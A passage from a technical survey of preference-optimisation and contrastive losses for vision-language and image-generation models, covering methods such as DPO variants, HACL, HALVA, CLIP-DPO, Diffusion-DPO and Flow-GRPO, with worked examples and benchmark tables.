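| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

IC-VCO has the highest average in every column, and the edited pairs helped every method. But its lead on the better data is only 1.24 points for one model and 0.48 for the other. About two thirds of the lead over SymMPO on the Interleave model comes from BLINK, a perception benchmark that includes questions about several images, which IC-VCO also trains on. On AMBER's yes/no questions, IC-VCO averaged 81.8, below SymMPO's 82.6. Its accuracy on relations between objects fell from 74.5% before training to 70.5%, which may be because only 828 of the edited pairs concern relations.

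Every method also started with fine-tuning on the correct responses, so the improvement over the original models includes the effect of that stage. SymMPO ran without its DPO term because the data had no separate rejected responses. Deng and colleagues gave DPO both halves of each example, so the DPO row amounts to SymMPO's pair loss without the margin and anchor terms. On the edited pairs, those two terms add 1.7 points for the Interleave model and almost nothing for OneVision. The anchor is probably the more important of the two, since removing it from IC-VCO lowered the Interleave score from 63.35 to 61.15. Removing the distillation term lowered it only to 63.04, and removing single-image training lowered it to 62.69.

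In the same experiments, Deng and colleagues directly tested whether the uncancelled partition functions do harm. When they replaced DPO's comparison of two responses with a comparison of two images, the average score fell by 1.97 points on the synthetic pairs and 0.56 on the edited ones. They also put both images in the prompt and compared the same response under the two instructions, instead of two responses under the same instruction. This lowered the score too, but by less.

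The pair loss could do better than an image comparison even if the partition functions made no difference, because it penalises a general drift towards one kind of text, which an image comparison largely ignores. The ranking of complete methods doesn't show whether the partition functions matter, since S-VCO, in which they don't cancel, scored below SymMPO on the Interleave model and above it on OneVision.

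## Contrastive losses on image and text embeddings

All the losses so far compare the probabilities of written responses. Another way to link text to images is to contrast the vectors (embeddings) that a model computes for them, as CLIP's training does. This loss can fall without changing the text the model generates.

### DPO as a two-way softmax

Since σ(a − b) = e^a/(e^a + e^b), the DPO loss on a pair with implicit rewards r̂_w and r̂_l is

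$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l}}$$

The DPO loss is InfoNCE, the loss used to train CLIP, with only two candidates and with implicit rewards in place of similarities s divided by the temperature τ. InfoNCA also uses implicit rewards but allows more than two candidates.

The gradients match too, because in both losses the push on a wrong candidate's score equals its softmax probability, which for DPO is the weight σ(−Δ). Wrong candidates that score almost as well as the right one, called hard negatives, therefore have the most effect. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.05 to three unrelated ones. At τ = 0.07 the loss is only 0.08, so the model has little left to learn from this example. Adding a caption with one wrong detail and a similarity of 0.28 raises the loss to 0.61, and this caption gets 90% of the downward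 push.

The main difference is that DPO scores the probability of a response, which depends on the image and the text together, whereas an embedding loss compares vectors computed separately for each. Scoring 64 responses under 64 images with DPO would take 4,096 passes through the model, one for each pair. An embedding loss needs only 128 passes, one for each image and each text, because comparing the resulting vectors takes very little compute. CLIP can therefore use thousands of negatives per image, while DPO uses one.

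Most of the negatives for an image are captions of other images in the batch. Nobody has checked that these captions don't also describe the image, and one like "a dog on the grass" may fit several pictures. In DPO, by contrast, the rejected response answers the same prompt as the preferred one and has been labelled as worse.

InfoNCE also has no reference model. DPO starts with a loss of log 2 on every pair and measures change from there, whereas InfoNCE starts with a low loss on any pair that the encoder already separates. InfoNCE doesn't keep the vectors near their starting positions, which can cause problems if another network has learned to use them.

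### Hallucinated captions as hard negatives

In *Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model* (2023), Jiang, Xu and colleagues applied an embedding loss inside vision-language models. They ran images and captions separately through LLaVA's language model and compared the resulting vectors. The image and caption vectors formed separate clusters, and the vectors for captions with hallucinations were mixed in with those for correct captions.

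Their method, hallucination-augmented contrastive learning (HACL), works as follows:

1. **Write the negatives.** GPT-4 rewrites each caption at about the same length, with objects or details that contradict the image.
2. **Get the vectors.** The image's vectors go through the language model with an end-of-sequence token after them, and the final layer's output at that token becomes the image vector u_i. The correct caption gives v_i in the same way, and the hallucinated one gives v̇_i.
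3. **Contrast them.** The hallucinated caption joins the other captions as a negative for its own image.

Write f(u, v) for a positive score that is higher for more similar vectors, such as e^(s(u,v)/τ). The image-to-text loss for image i is then

$$-\log\frac{f(u_i,v_i)}{f(u_i,v_i)+f(u_i,\dot v_i)+\sum_{k\neq i}f(u_i,v_k)}$$

The text-to-image loss has no extra negative. HACL adds the average of the two losses to the ordinary text-generation loss during the first stage of training, which normally trains only the connector. Fine-tuning on instructions then proceeds as usual. Jiang and colleagues kept a queue of 16,384 earlier examples to have enough negatives despite small batches.

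HACL was tested on three 7-billion-parameter models. POPE, one of the benchmarks, consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The table gives the average F1 on POPE and the MMHal-Bench score.

| Model | Original | With contrast | With contrast and hallucinated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, POPE | 66.5 | 69.2 | 78.3 |
| LLaVA, MMHal-Bench | 1.55 | 1.67 | 2.08 |
| MiniGPT-4, POPE | 47.4 | 53.5 | 77.5 |
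| MiniGPT-4, MMHal-Bench | 1.39 | 1.45 | 1.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MMHal-Bench | 2.08 | 2.09 | 2.13 |

Most of the gain comes from the hallucinated captions. In plots of 200 images and their captions, ordinary contrastive training brought the image and caption clusters closer but left hallucinated captions mixed in with correct ones. Adding hallucinated captions to training separated them from the correct ones.

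HACL's large gains are on weak models. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.6% of POPE's questions, and a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 66.7. After HACL, it answered "yes" 48% of the time, close to the correct 50%. LLaVA-1.5 never had this problem and improved much less. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 52% to 50%, a difference of about two answers out of 96.

HACL can only affect the model's responses indirectly. The vector it trains comes from a token placed after the image, and the model doesn't use that token when it generates a response. Any benefit has to come from the connector, which learns to pass on the details that separate right captions from wrong ones.

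Hard negatives may also teach a model the habits of whoever wrote them. *RLAIF-V* and other on-policy methods avoid this by using the policy's own mistakes as negatives, and *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) does something similar for video. At each step of a caption, a frozen copy of the model picks its most likely token outside a list of the correct objects and actions, their synonyms and broader terms for them. The resulting caption contains the errors that this model is most likely to make. Another precaution is to repeat the evaluation with blank grey images, as *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) does, since any improvement that remains without the picture can't come from better vision.

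### HALVA: the same negatives, but in the output

Researchers can also use hallucinated text to train a model's output probabilities. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) changed phrases in correct responses, so that "a young man in a white shirt" became "a young woman in a black dress". They took many of the replacements from things that often appear together, because models tend to hallucinate these. LLaVA-1.5, for example, hallucinated a tie in a picture of a wedding cake.

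Let p_i^c be the probability of the i-th correct phrase given the image and the preceding words, and p_i^h that of its hallucinated counterpart. The loss, averaged over n phrases, has the form

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_i^c}{p_i^c+p_i^h}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first part is again a two-way softmax. It ignores unchanged words, whereas RLHF-V only gives them less weight than corrected words. The second part is the token-level KL divergence from a frozen reference model, multiplied by a coefficient α.

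The reference model plays a different role here than in DPO. If the probabilities of "man" and "woman" are 0.6 and 0.2, the contrastive loss starts at 0.29, whereas DPO's would start at 0.69 and push harder on a distinction the model already makes. Training also explicitly limits how far HALVA, the resulting model, drifts from the reference model, a drift that DPO does not measure.

A weakness is that later phrases in the two texts follow different words. The loss compares "white shirt" after "man" with "black dress" after "woman", so it partly trains the model to continue a sentence that already contains an error. Like ordinary DPO, it also compares two texts for a single image, so the model can learn preferences that ignore the image.

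Sarkar and colleagues report improvements of up to 13.4% in F1 on questions that test for hallucination, and a reduction of up to 4.2% in the hallucination rate of descriptions. They also found that the model kept its general abilities and stayed closer to its starting point than one trained with HA-DPO, an earlier method that applies DPO to pairs labelled by GPT-4.

### Preference training for CLIP itself

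CLIP doesn't write anything, but it can choose a caption from a list. Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization*, treat that choice as a policy. For an image m and K captions, with image vector I(m) and text vectors T(y), the policy is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid m)=\frac{e^{I_\theta(m)\cdot T(y)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{I_\theta(m)\cdot T(y_k)/\tau}}$$

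DPO, IPO and KTO then apply unchanged. However, the original reason for DPO largely disappears, because the partition function is a sum over K captions, which is easy to compute.

Their main test was the typographic attack, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object. CLIP may classify a dog as a cat if the word "cat" is on the picture. The caption for the real object is y_w and the caption for the written word is y_l. If the text encoder is frozen, the normalising sums cancel and the gap between the two log-ratios is

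$$h=\frac{1}{\tau}\big(I_\theta(m)-I_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)\big)\cdot\big(T(y_w)-T(y_l)\big)$$

Training therefore moves the image vector in the direction from the wrong caption to the right one. Razin and colleagues used the same geometry to explain falling likelihoods in language models, and the same side effect can occur here. Suppose the text vectors are (1, 0) for the right caption, "dog", (0, 1) for the wrong caption, "cat", and (0.8, −0.6) for a third caption, "wolf". Moving the image vector by (0.1, −0.1) raises its similarity to "dog" by 0.1 and lowers its similarity to "cat" by 0.1, but raises its similarity to "wolf" by 0.14.

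To protect the rest of CLIP's knowledge, Afzali and colleagues add a KL penalty on clean images without misleading text:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid m)\big)\big]$$

The settings, chosen by experiment, were λ = 1 for DPO and λ = 0.01 for IPO and KTO. On clean images, the preference losses kept the model closer to the original than ordinary cross-entropy training did.

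Training used 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and testing used eight other datasets. With misleading text on the images, average accuracy was 31.3% for the original CLIP, 49.0% after DPO, 51.1% after IPO and 51.7% after KTO. The best earlier defence, PAINT, which blends the weights of the original and a fine-tuned model, reached 46.3%. Nearly half of KTO's lead over PAINT comes from one dataset of satellite photographs, where KTO was 19.6 points ahead. On the other seven datasets, its lead averaged 3.4 points.

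Training for robustness lowered accuracy on some clean images. With KTO, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 40.7% on a dataset of textures, though it rose from 43.0% to 46.3% on the satellite photographs. The main comparison also lacks a CLIP model trained on the same images with an ordinary contrastive loss, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the preference losses rather than the data.

A second version trains only a matrix applied to CLIP's vectors. After training, the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions) are raised to a power t, and changing t shifts the model between reading the written word and recognising the object. The same technique can reduce gender bias. In one example, the top ten images for "an image of a police" went from two women and eight men to five of each.

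*Guiding Cross-Modal Representations with MLLM Priors via Preference Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to image search. A vision-language model scores how well images and texts match, and the loss trains a retrieval model to rank them in the same order, giving more weight to pairs with a larger difference in score. The method drops DPO's reference model, which makes the loss essentially InfoNCE with two candidates, plus the weighting and a better source of negatives.

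### CLIP as the judge for DPO

*CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) uses a CLIP encoder to label preference pairs, then trains a vision-language model on them with the ordinary DPO loss. CLIP's embeddings affect the loss only through the labels.

The first experiment tested whether CLIP can spot hallucinations. GPT-4 added errors to 1,000 detailed captions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the wrong version a higher likelihood than the original in 61 cases of invented objects, 76 of wrong attributes and 119 of wrong relations. Among these cases, CLIP ranked the original higher in 83% of those with invented objects and at least 59% of those with each of the other error types. This shows that CLIP makes different mistakes from LLaVA, but not that CLIP is a better judge, because the test leaves out the 88% to 94% of pairs that LLaVA ranked correctly.

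Ouali and colleagues built the dataset by having three small models from the MobileVLM-v2 family each generate five captions per image. They discarded captions with low CLIP scores. They also discarded long captions, because CLIP was trained mostly on short text. They then paired captions of similar length whose scores differed by more than 2 points, and kept the pair with the largest difference for each image. With 50,000 question-and-answer pairs added, the dataset had 750,000 pairs, produced without human labels or GPT-4.

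The results on AMBER, before and after training, were:

| Model | Descriptions with a hallucination | Objects covered | Yes/no F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% → 16.6% | 51.0% → 47.8% | 74.7 → 82.9 |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 8.9% → 10.8% | 39.6% → 38.9% | 66.5 → 74.9 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 11.1% → 13.1% | 38.7% → 41.5% | 76.7 → 80.3 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 10.4% → 10.1% | 38.9% → 38.0% | 74.1 → 80.5 |

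Answers to yes/no questions improved for every model, but descriptions clearly improved only for LLaVA. The MobileVLM-v2 models that wrote the training captions already hallucinated far less and mentioned fewer objects than LLaVA. LLaVA may therefore have learned some of their more cautious style, although pairing captions of similar length should limit this.

The choice of CLIP model matters more than the choice of loss. Ouali and colleagues compared both using the AMBER score, which averages the yes/no F1 with 100 minus the percentage of mentioned objects that are hallucinated. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 81.4 before training and 85.3 after training with the best CLIP model as judge. When the judge was the original ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, the type of encoder that these vision-language models already contain, the model scored 79.8. A SigLIP encoder of similar size gave 85.0,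 so size doesn't fully explain the difference. Perhaps a judge that makes the same mistakes as the model provides little useful training signal. Replacing DPO with IPO, KTO or SLiC gave scores between 83.2 and 83.6.

CLIP-DPO also improved image classification, in which the model names the main object and a text encoder matches its answer to a list of classes. LLaVA's average over nine datasets rose from 40.0% to 47.4%. The model's average on six general benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 67.9.

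### Adding an embedding loss to a preference loss

The obvious next step is to train a vision-language model on both at once:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}}$$

Few published methods seem to add a contrastive loss on image and text embeddings to a direct preference loss. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey, lists the losses of many multimodal DPO methods. Methods such as CHiP and video-SALMONN 2 add further preference losses, KL penalties or likelihood terms to DPO, but these terms all act on output probabilities rather than embeddings. The closest match may be *HSCL-RL*, in which Song and Huang (2024) combine contrastive learning on hallucinated text with reinforcement learning. They report lower hallucination rates but don't use a direct preference loss.

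There is thus no established way to choose λ. HACL gives its contrastive and generation losses equal weight. Methods that add up several output losses usually tune the weights by trial and error. *MCM-DPO* (2025), which trains models to write alternative text for images, has seven preference terms in three groups, and group weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 worked best. *AdPO* (2025) adds a loss on images altered to mislead the model. Raising λ made its model more resistant to such images but worse on clean ones, so the two goals conflict at least partly.

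Whether preference and embedding losses compete depends on their gradients, g_P and g_C. A small training step of size η changes the preference loss by about

$$-\eta\big(\lVert g_P\rVert^2+\lambda\,g_P\cdot g_C\big)$$

Suppose that the preference gradient has length 1, the embedding gradient has length 4, and the cosine between them is −0.5. With λ = 0.25 the bracket is 0.5, so the preference loss still falls. But DPO's gradient shrinks as the policy learns, and at a margin of 3 it is roughly a tenth of its initial size. If the embedding gradient stays the same, the bracket is then −0.04 and the preference loss rises. A λ that works at the start of training can therefore be too large later.

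The best available evidence of such a conflict comes from HACL. When Jiang and colleagues trained the language model as well as the connector in the first stage, LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE fell from 87.3 to 68.9, and its score on MME, a general benchmark, fell from 1,530 to 459. Training the image encoder instead did no harm and slightly improved some scores. They suspect that the contrastive loss and the poor quality of first-stage data together disrupted the language model's representations. They didn't train the language model on the same data without the contrastive loss, so we don't know how much of the damage that loss caused. The result is still a reason for caution about adding such a loss to DPO, which normally does train the language model. It would be safer to use HACL in the first stage and DPO after fine-tuning, which also removes the need to choose λ. However, the later training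 could undo some of the contrastive loss's benefits.

A separate embedding loss may also be unnecessary. If the image encoder isn't frozen, DPO's gradient reaches it through the language model and changes the image vectors. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) found that DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on benchmarks of hallucination, captioning and robustness, and attributed this to the more detailed signal that comparing two responses sends to the encoder. Comparing DPO with supervised fine-tuning doesn't show whether adding InfoNCE to DPO would improve the encoder further.

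## Preference losses for models that generate images

Each preference example for a text-to-image model consists of a prompt x and two images, m_w and m_l, with m_w preferred. Most of these models are diffusion models. DPO needs the probability of a finished image, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023) instead compares how well the policy and the reference model remove noise from each image.

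### Why the probability of an image is out of reach

To train a diffusion model, developers take a clean image m_0 and add random noise to it over T steps, until almost nothing else is left. After t steps the image is

$$m_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;m_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where ε is the noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A network receives m_t, the prompt and t, and learns to predict ε by minimising the squared error. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step.

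Each of these steps has a Gaussian distribution, so one can compute the probability of any single path from m_T to m_0. But infinitely many paths lead to the same image, and the image's probability is an integral over all of them:

$$p_\theta(m_0\mid x)=\int p_\theta(m_{0:T}\mid x)\,dm_{1:T}$$

*PopAlign* (2024) calls this infeasible to compute. Text doesn't have this problem because a language model writes tokens in order, so there is only one path to each sequence.

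### From whole paths to denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO first moves the reward from the image to the whole path. The RLHF objective then applies to paths, with a KL penalty on the difference between the two models' distributions over paths. This penalty is at least as large as one on the finished images would be. The derivation of DPO goes through as before, and Z(x) cancels because both images have the same prompt. The loss on a pair is

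$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(m^w_{0:T}\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(m^w_{0:T}\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(m^l_{0:T}\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(m^l_{0:T}\mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

where the average is over the paths by which the policy could have reached each image.

The dataset contains only finished images, so the denoising paths that produced them are unknown. Diffusion-DPO approximates these paths by adding noise to the finished images, as in ordinary diffusion training. The better the model has learned to reverse the noise, the more accurate the approximation is.

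The log-ratio of a path is the sum of the log-ratios of its T steps, and computing all of them for every pair would be slow. Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the loss at the average margin is never higher than the average of the losses at the separate margins. Training can therefore pick one random step per pair and minimise an upper bound on the full loss. With two steps whose margins are 2 and −2, for example, the average margin is 0, which gives a loss of 0.693, but the average of the two losses is 1.127. Minimising the bound trains the policy to favour m_w at every noise level, even if a lead at one level could make up for a deficit at another. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, objects that different stages of generation affect different aspects of the image, and describes later methods that give the stages separate preference signals.

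The last step uses the Gaussian form. The log-probability of a Gaussian step is, up to a constant, minus a scaled squared error. Write e_θ(m) for the squared error of the policy's noise prediction on a noisy copy of m, and e_ref(m) for the reference model's error on the same copy. The final loss, in the form that *ColorFLUX* (2026) gives, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{2}\big[\big(e_{\mathrm{ref}}(m_w)-e_\theta(m_w)\big)-\big(e_{\mathrm{ref}}(m_l)-e_\theta(m_l)\big)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

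For image models, the reduction in an image's denoising error relative to the reference model replaces its log-ratio. β also absorbs the number of diffusion timesteps, T, and a weight for the noise level, so its values aren't comparable with those for text. As with text, a training step takes four forward passes and doesn't require generating samples.

The errors in this example are invented, with β = 10:

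| Policy | Error on m_w | Error on m_l | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference model | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Better on m_w, worse on m_l | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Worse on both | 1.20 | 1.70 | 2.0 | 0.127 |

In the second row, the policy's error is 0.10 lower than the reference model's on m_w and 0.10 higher on m_l, so the margin is 5 × 0.20 = 1. The policy in the third row has the lowest loss, although it has become worse at denoising the image people preferred.

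### Pick-a-Pic

The usual training data come from *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), which collected preferences through a public web app. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The first version of the dataset had 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. According to *FestDPO* (2026), which adapts DPO to generators that need only a few denoising steps, the second version has 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts. The images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

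Kirstain and colleagues also used the data to train PickScore, a version of CLIP that predicts which image a user will choose. It scored 70.5% on held-out choices, with half a point for each case where only the prediction or the user's choice was a tie. Random guessing scored 56.8% and human annotators 68.0%. The annotators, who were friends and colleagues of the team, didn't know what the user had in mind, and people's tastes differ. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the dataset's user identifiers to fit separate rewards for the 631 users with the most pairs. A single DPO loss on the whole dataset averages over these differences in taste.

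PickScore's ranking of nine image generators correlated at 0.917 with human rankings, so researchers often use it in place of human judges. Its scores are less independent for models trained on Pick-a-Pic, because PickScore was trained on the same human choices. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it sometimes scores an attractive image above one that is faithful to the prompt.

### Results on Stable Diffusion

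*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on two open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5) and the larger SDXL. The table gives scores from two learned reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, and higher is better for both. The last row adds a safeguard that Fu and colleagues propose.

| Training | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: ImageReward |
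|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.209 | −0.05 | 0.229 | 0.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.217 | 0.66 | 0.223 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.213 | 0.17 | 0.229 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.217 | 0.62 | 0.231 | 1.03 |

Fine-tuning did better than Diffusion-DPO on SD 1.5 but made SDXL worse. *InPO* (2025) attributes the decline to the Pick-a-Pic dataset, whose images are worse than those SDXL already generates. Imitating these images lowers quality, but SDXL can still learn from the difference between two of them, as language models did in Geng and colleagues' delta learning experiments.

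The improvement on SDXL is small by these measures. Fu and colleagues found no change in PickScore after Diffusion-DPO, while *InPO* reports a rise equivalent to one from 0.228 to 0.231 on prompts from the same benchmark. Because the two evaluations disagree about whether PickScore rose at all, it can't establish on its own how much improvement people would notice.

### When both denoising errors rise

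The case in the third row of the invented example also occurs in practice. When Fu and colleagues trained SD 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, the margin grew as intended, but the denoising errors on both the preferred and rejected images increased, which is the denoising counterpart of likelihood displacement in text. With longer training, colours became oversaturated, textures developed artefacts, and the automatic scores levelled off or fell.

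Their remedy reduces the push on the rejected image. Let L_w and L_l be half the amount by which the policy's error exceeds the reference model's on each image, with gradients g_w and g_l, and multiply the second gradient by λ. A small training step of size η then changes L_w by about

$$-\eta\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\lambda\,g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

If ‖g_w‖² = 1 and g_w · g_l = 2, a step at full strength (λ = 1) raises the error on the preferred image. Any λ up to 0.5 prevents this. The safeguard sets

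$$\lambda=(1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

with a maximum of 1, where μ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. If the two gradients don't conflict, λ stays at 1.

Calculating λ from the gradients of all the weights made each training step 72% slower, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients with respect to the network's output, which are already available. This makes the guarantee approximate, and μ has to compensate for the error. For SD 1.5 they set μ to 0.9, so when the two gradients are similar, the rejected image contributes only about a tenth as much to the update as it usually would. Training is then close to fine-tuning on the preferred image, which may be why the safeguarded loss and fine-tuning score about the same on SD 1.5. A constant λ also achieved roughly two thirds of the safeguard's improvement in PickScore. The case for the safeguard is stronger on SDXL, where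 fine-tuning does harm and the safeguarded loss scores slightly higher than plain Diffusion-DPO.

DPOP, which penalises a model for lowering the probability of the preferred text response, helped less on SD 1.5, with an ImageReward score of 0.37. Fu and colleagues suggest that this penalty, designed for language models, doesn't fully suit diffusion training.

### On-policy pairs and reinforcement learning

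A fixed dataset quickly becomes outdated as generators improve, so developers also build pairs from the policy's own images, as they do with text. The survey *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (2025) calls this online DPO and includes OnlineVPO, which applies it to video, among its examples.

Many recent generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity instead of noise. The velocity is the direction in which to move a noisy image to make it cleaner. *ColorFLUX* adapts the Diffusion-DPO loss by replacing the noise with the velocity and letting β vary with the noise level. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), much of the research on these generators turned to online reinforcement learning from mid-2025.

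The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates a group of images for one prompt, and a scorer gives each image a reward. An image's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training makes the steps that led to images with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

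Flow-matching models normally follow a deterministic path, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. This leaves GRPO with no alternative steps to explore and no step probabilities to adjust. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds controlled noise to each step during training, which gives each step a Gaussian probability. The policy has just generated the images, so their paths are known and the method doesn't need the substitute paths used in Diffusion-DPO.

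Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%. Accuracy at rendering text inside images rose from 59% to 92%. Liu and colleagues report very little reward hacking. Both gains are far larger than those Diffusion-DPO achieved on SDXL, but the tasks are different. A count or a written word is either right or wrong, which gives a clearer signal than users' preferences do.

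When the reward is a matter of taste, dividing by the standard deviation can turn a negligible difference in score into a strong training signal. For example, rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) returns to comparisons, using pairwise preferences between the generated images as the reward.

The other drawback is that training takes a lot of computation, because each image takes dozens of steps to generate and each prompt needs many images. *OP-GRPO* (2026) speeds up training by using off-policy data, which brings back some of the advantages of a fixed dataset.

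### Models that both read and generate images

Some models use one language model both to answer questions about images and to generate them. Preference training usually improves one of these abilities at a time. *UniGen* (2025) generates 20 images per prompt, makes pairs from them and applies ordinary DPO to image generation only, which didn't harm the model's understanding of images. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) uses one reward model to label pairs for both tasks, but trains separate image generators and vision-language models on them.

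In *HermesFlow*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained both abilities together in Show-o, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They started with 5,000 captioned images. For each image, the model wrote several captions. The caption most similar to the original became y_w, and the least similar became y_l. For each original caption, the model generated several images and answered questions about them. The image with the most correct answers became m_w, and the one with the fewest became m_l.

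Their loss is called Pair-DPO, like the unrelated loss for tissue slides, and the paper gives two versions of it. Write Δ_U for the margin between the captions and Δ_G for the margin between the images. The appendix adds two DPO losses, −log σ(Δ_U) − log σ(Δ_G), but the main text has −log σ(Δ_U Δ_G). These are not equivalent. If both margins are −2, both pairs are in the wrong order and the sum is 4.25, but the product is 4 and its loss is only 0.02. The product version couldn't even start training from the reference model, because both margins are then 0 and so is the gradient. The sum is presumably the one that produced the results:

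| Training of Show-o | POPE | MME | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 1,232.9 | 0.53 |
| DPO on captions | 80.8 | 1,242.2 | 0.58 |
| DPO on images | 80.5 | 1,239.3 | 0.70 |
| Both, one round | 81.1 | 1,246.7 | 0.68 |
| Both, three rounds | 81.4 | 1,249.7 | 0.69 |

Training on either caption pairs or image pairs slightly improved both image understanding and image generation, and training on both kinds didn't create a conflict. But the combination scored less than a point higher on POPE than caption pairs alone, and image pairs alone gave the highest GenEval score.

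Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, reached a more negative conclusion with the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro. They call their study the first to apply DPO to understanding and generation at once, but *HermesFlow* had done so a year earlier. Janus-Pro generates an image as 576 tokens, one at a time, from a fixed set of 16,384. The image's probability is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, as with text, and DPO applies unchanged.

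DPO on answers alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score for mentioning the right objects by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 6, although 42% of this gain came from longer answers. DPO on images alone barely lowered the loss, from 0.693 to 0.691, and the images matched their prompts no better than before. An equal mixture of the two losses erased the improvement in answers.

The gradients of the answer loss and the image loss were almost at right angles, so they didn't oppose each other. But the image gradient was about 14 times as long, largely because an image has far more tokens than an answer, so it dominated each update. Weights of about 0.93 for answers and 0.07 for images made their contributions to each update roughly equal. Rao and Rachuri say that such weights preserve the improvement in answers, but the gains were only 0.01 to 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

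They attribute the failure on images to the image tokens, which may not let the model distinguish good images from bad ones. Too little training could also explain the failure. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.691 means a gap of only about 0.04 between the log-ratios of two whole images. They used at most 288 image pairs and a learning rate of one millionth, whereas Yang and colleagues started from 5,000 captioned images and used a learning rate 20 times as high. The two models also generate images differently, since Show-o uses a form of diffusion on its image tokens.

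## Whether the combined objectives reduce hallucination

Adding image, symmetric or anchor terms to DPO is meant to reduce unsupported statements and make the model rely more on the image, without a loss of detail or general ability. A model can meet one of these aims and fail another. For example, a model that says very little makes few false statements, and one that answers "no" to every question never affirms an absent object. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the data and settings fixed and change only the loss.

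### Three losses on the same data

Liu and colleagues also included SymMPO in their comparison of DPO and mDPO. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each of the three losses, using the same 21,400 images and prompts, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The training data still differed slightly, because SymMPO also needs a preferred response for each second image.

| Measure | Before training | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
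|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench score | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 56.2% | 49.0% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| AMBER yes/no accuracy | 71.8% | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| AMBER yes/no F1 | 74.5 | 82.6 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| HallusionBench accuracy | 41.7% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 44.3% |
| Object HalBench: descriptions with a hallucination | 56.5% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Object HalBench: mentioned objects that are hallucinated | 27.9% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

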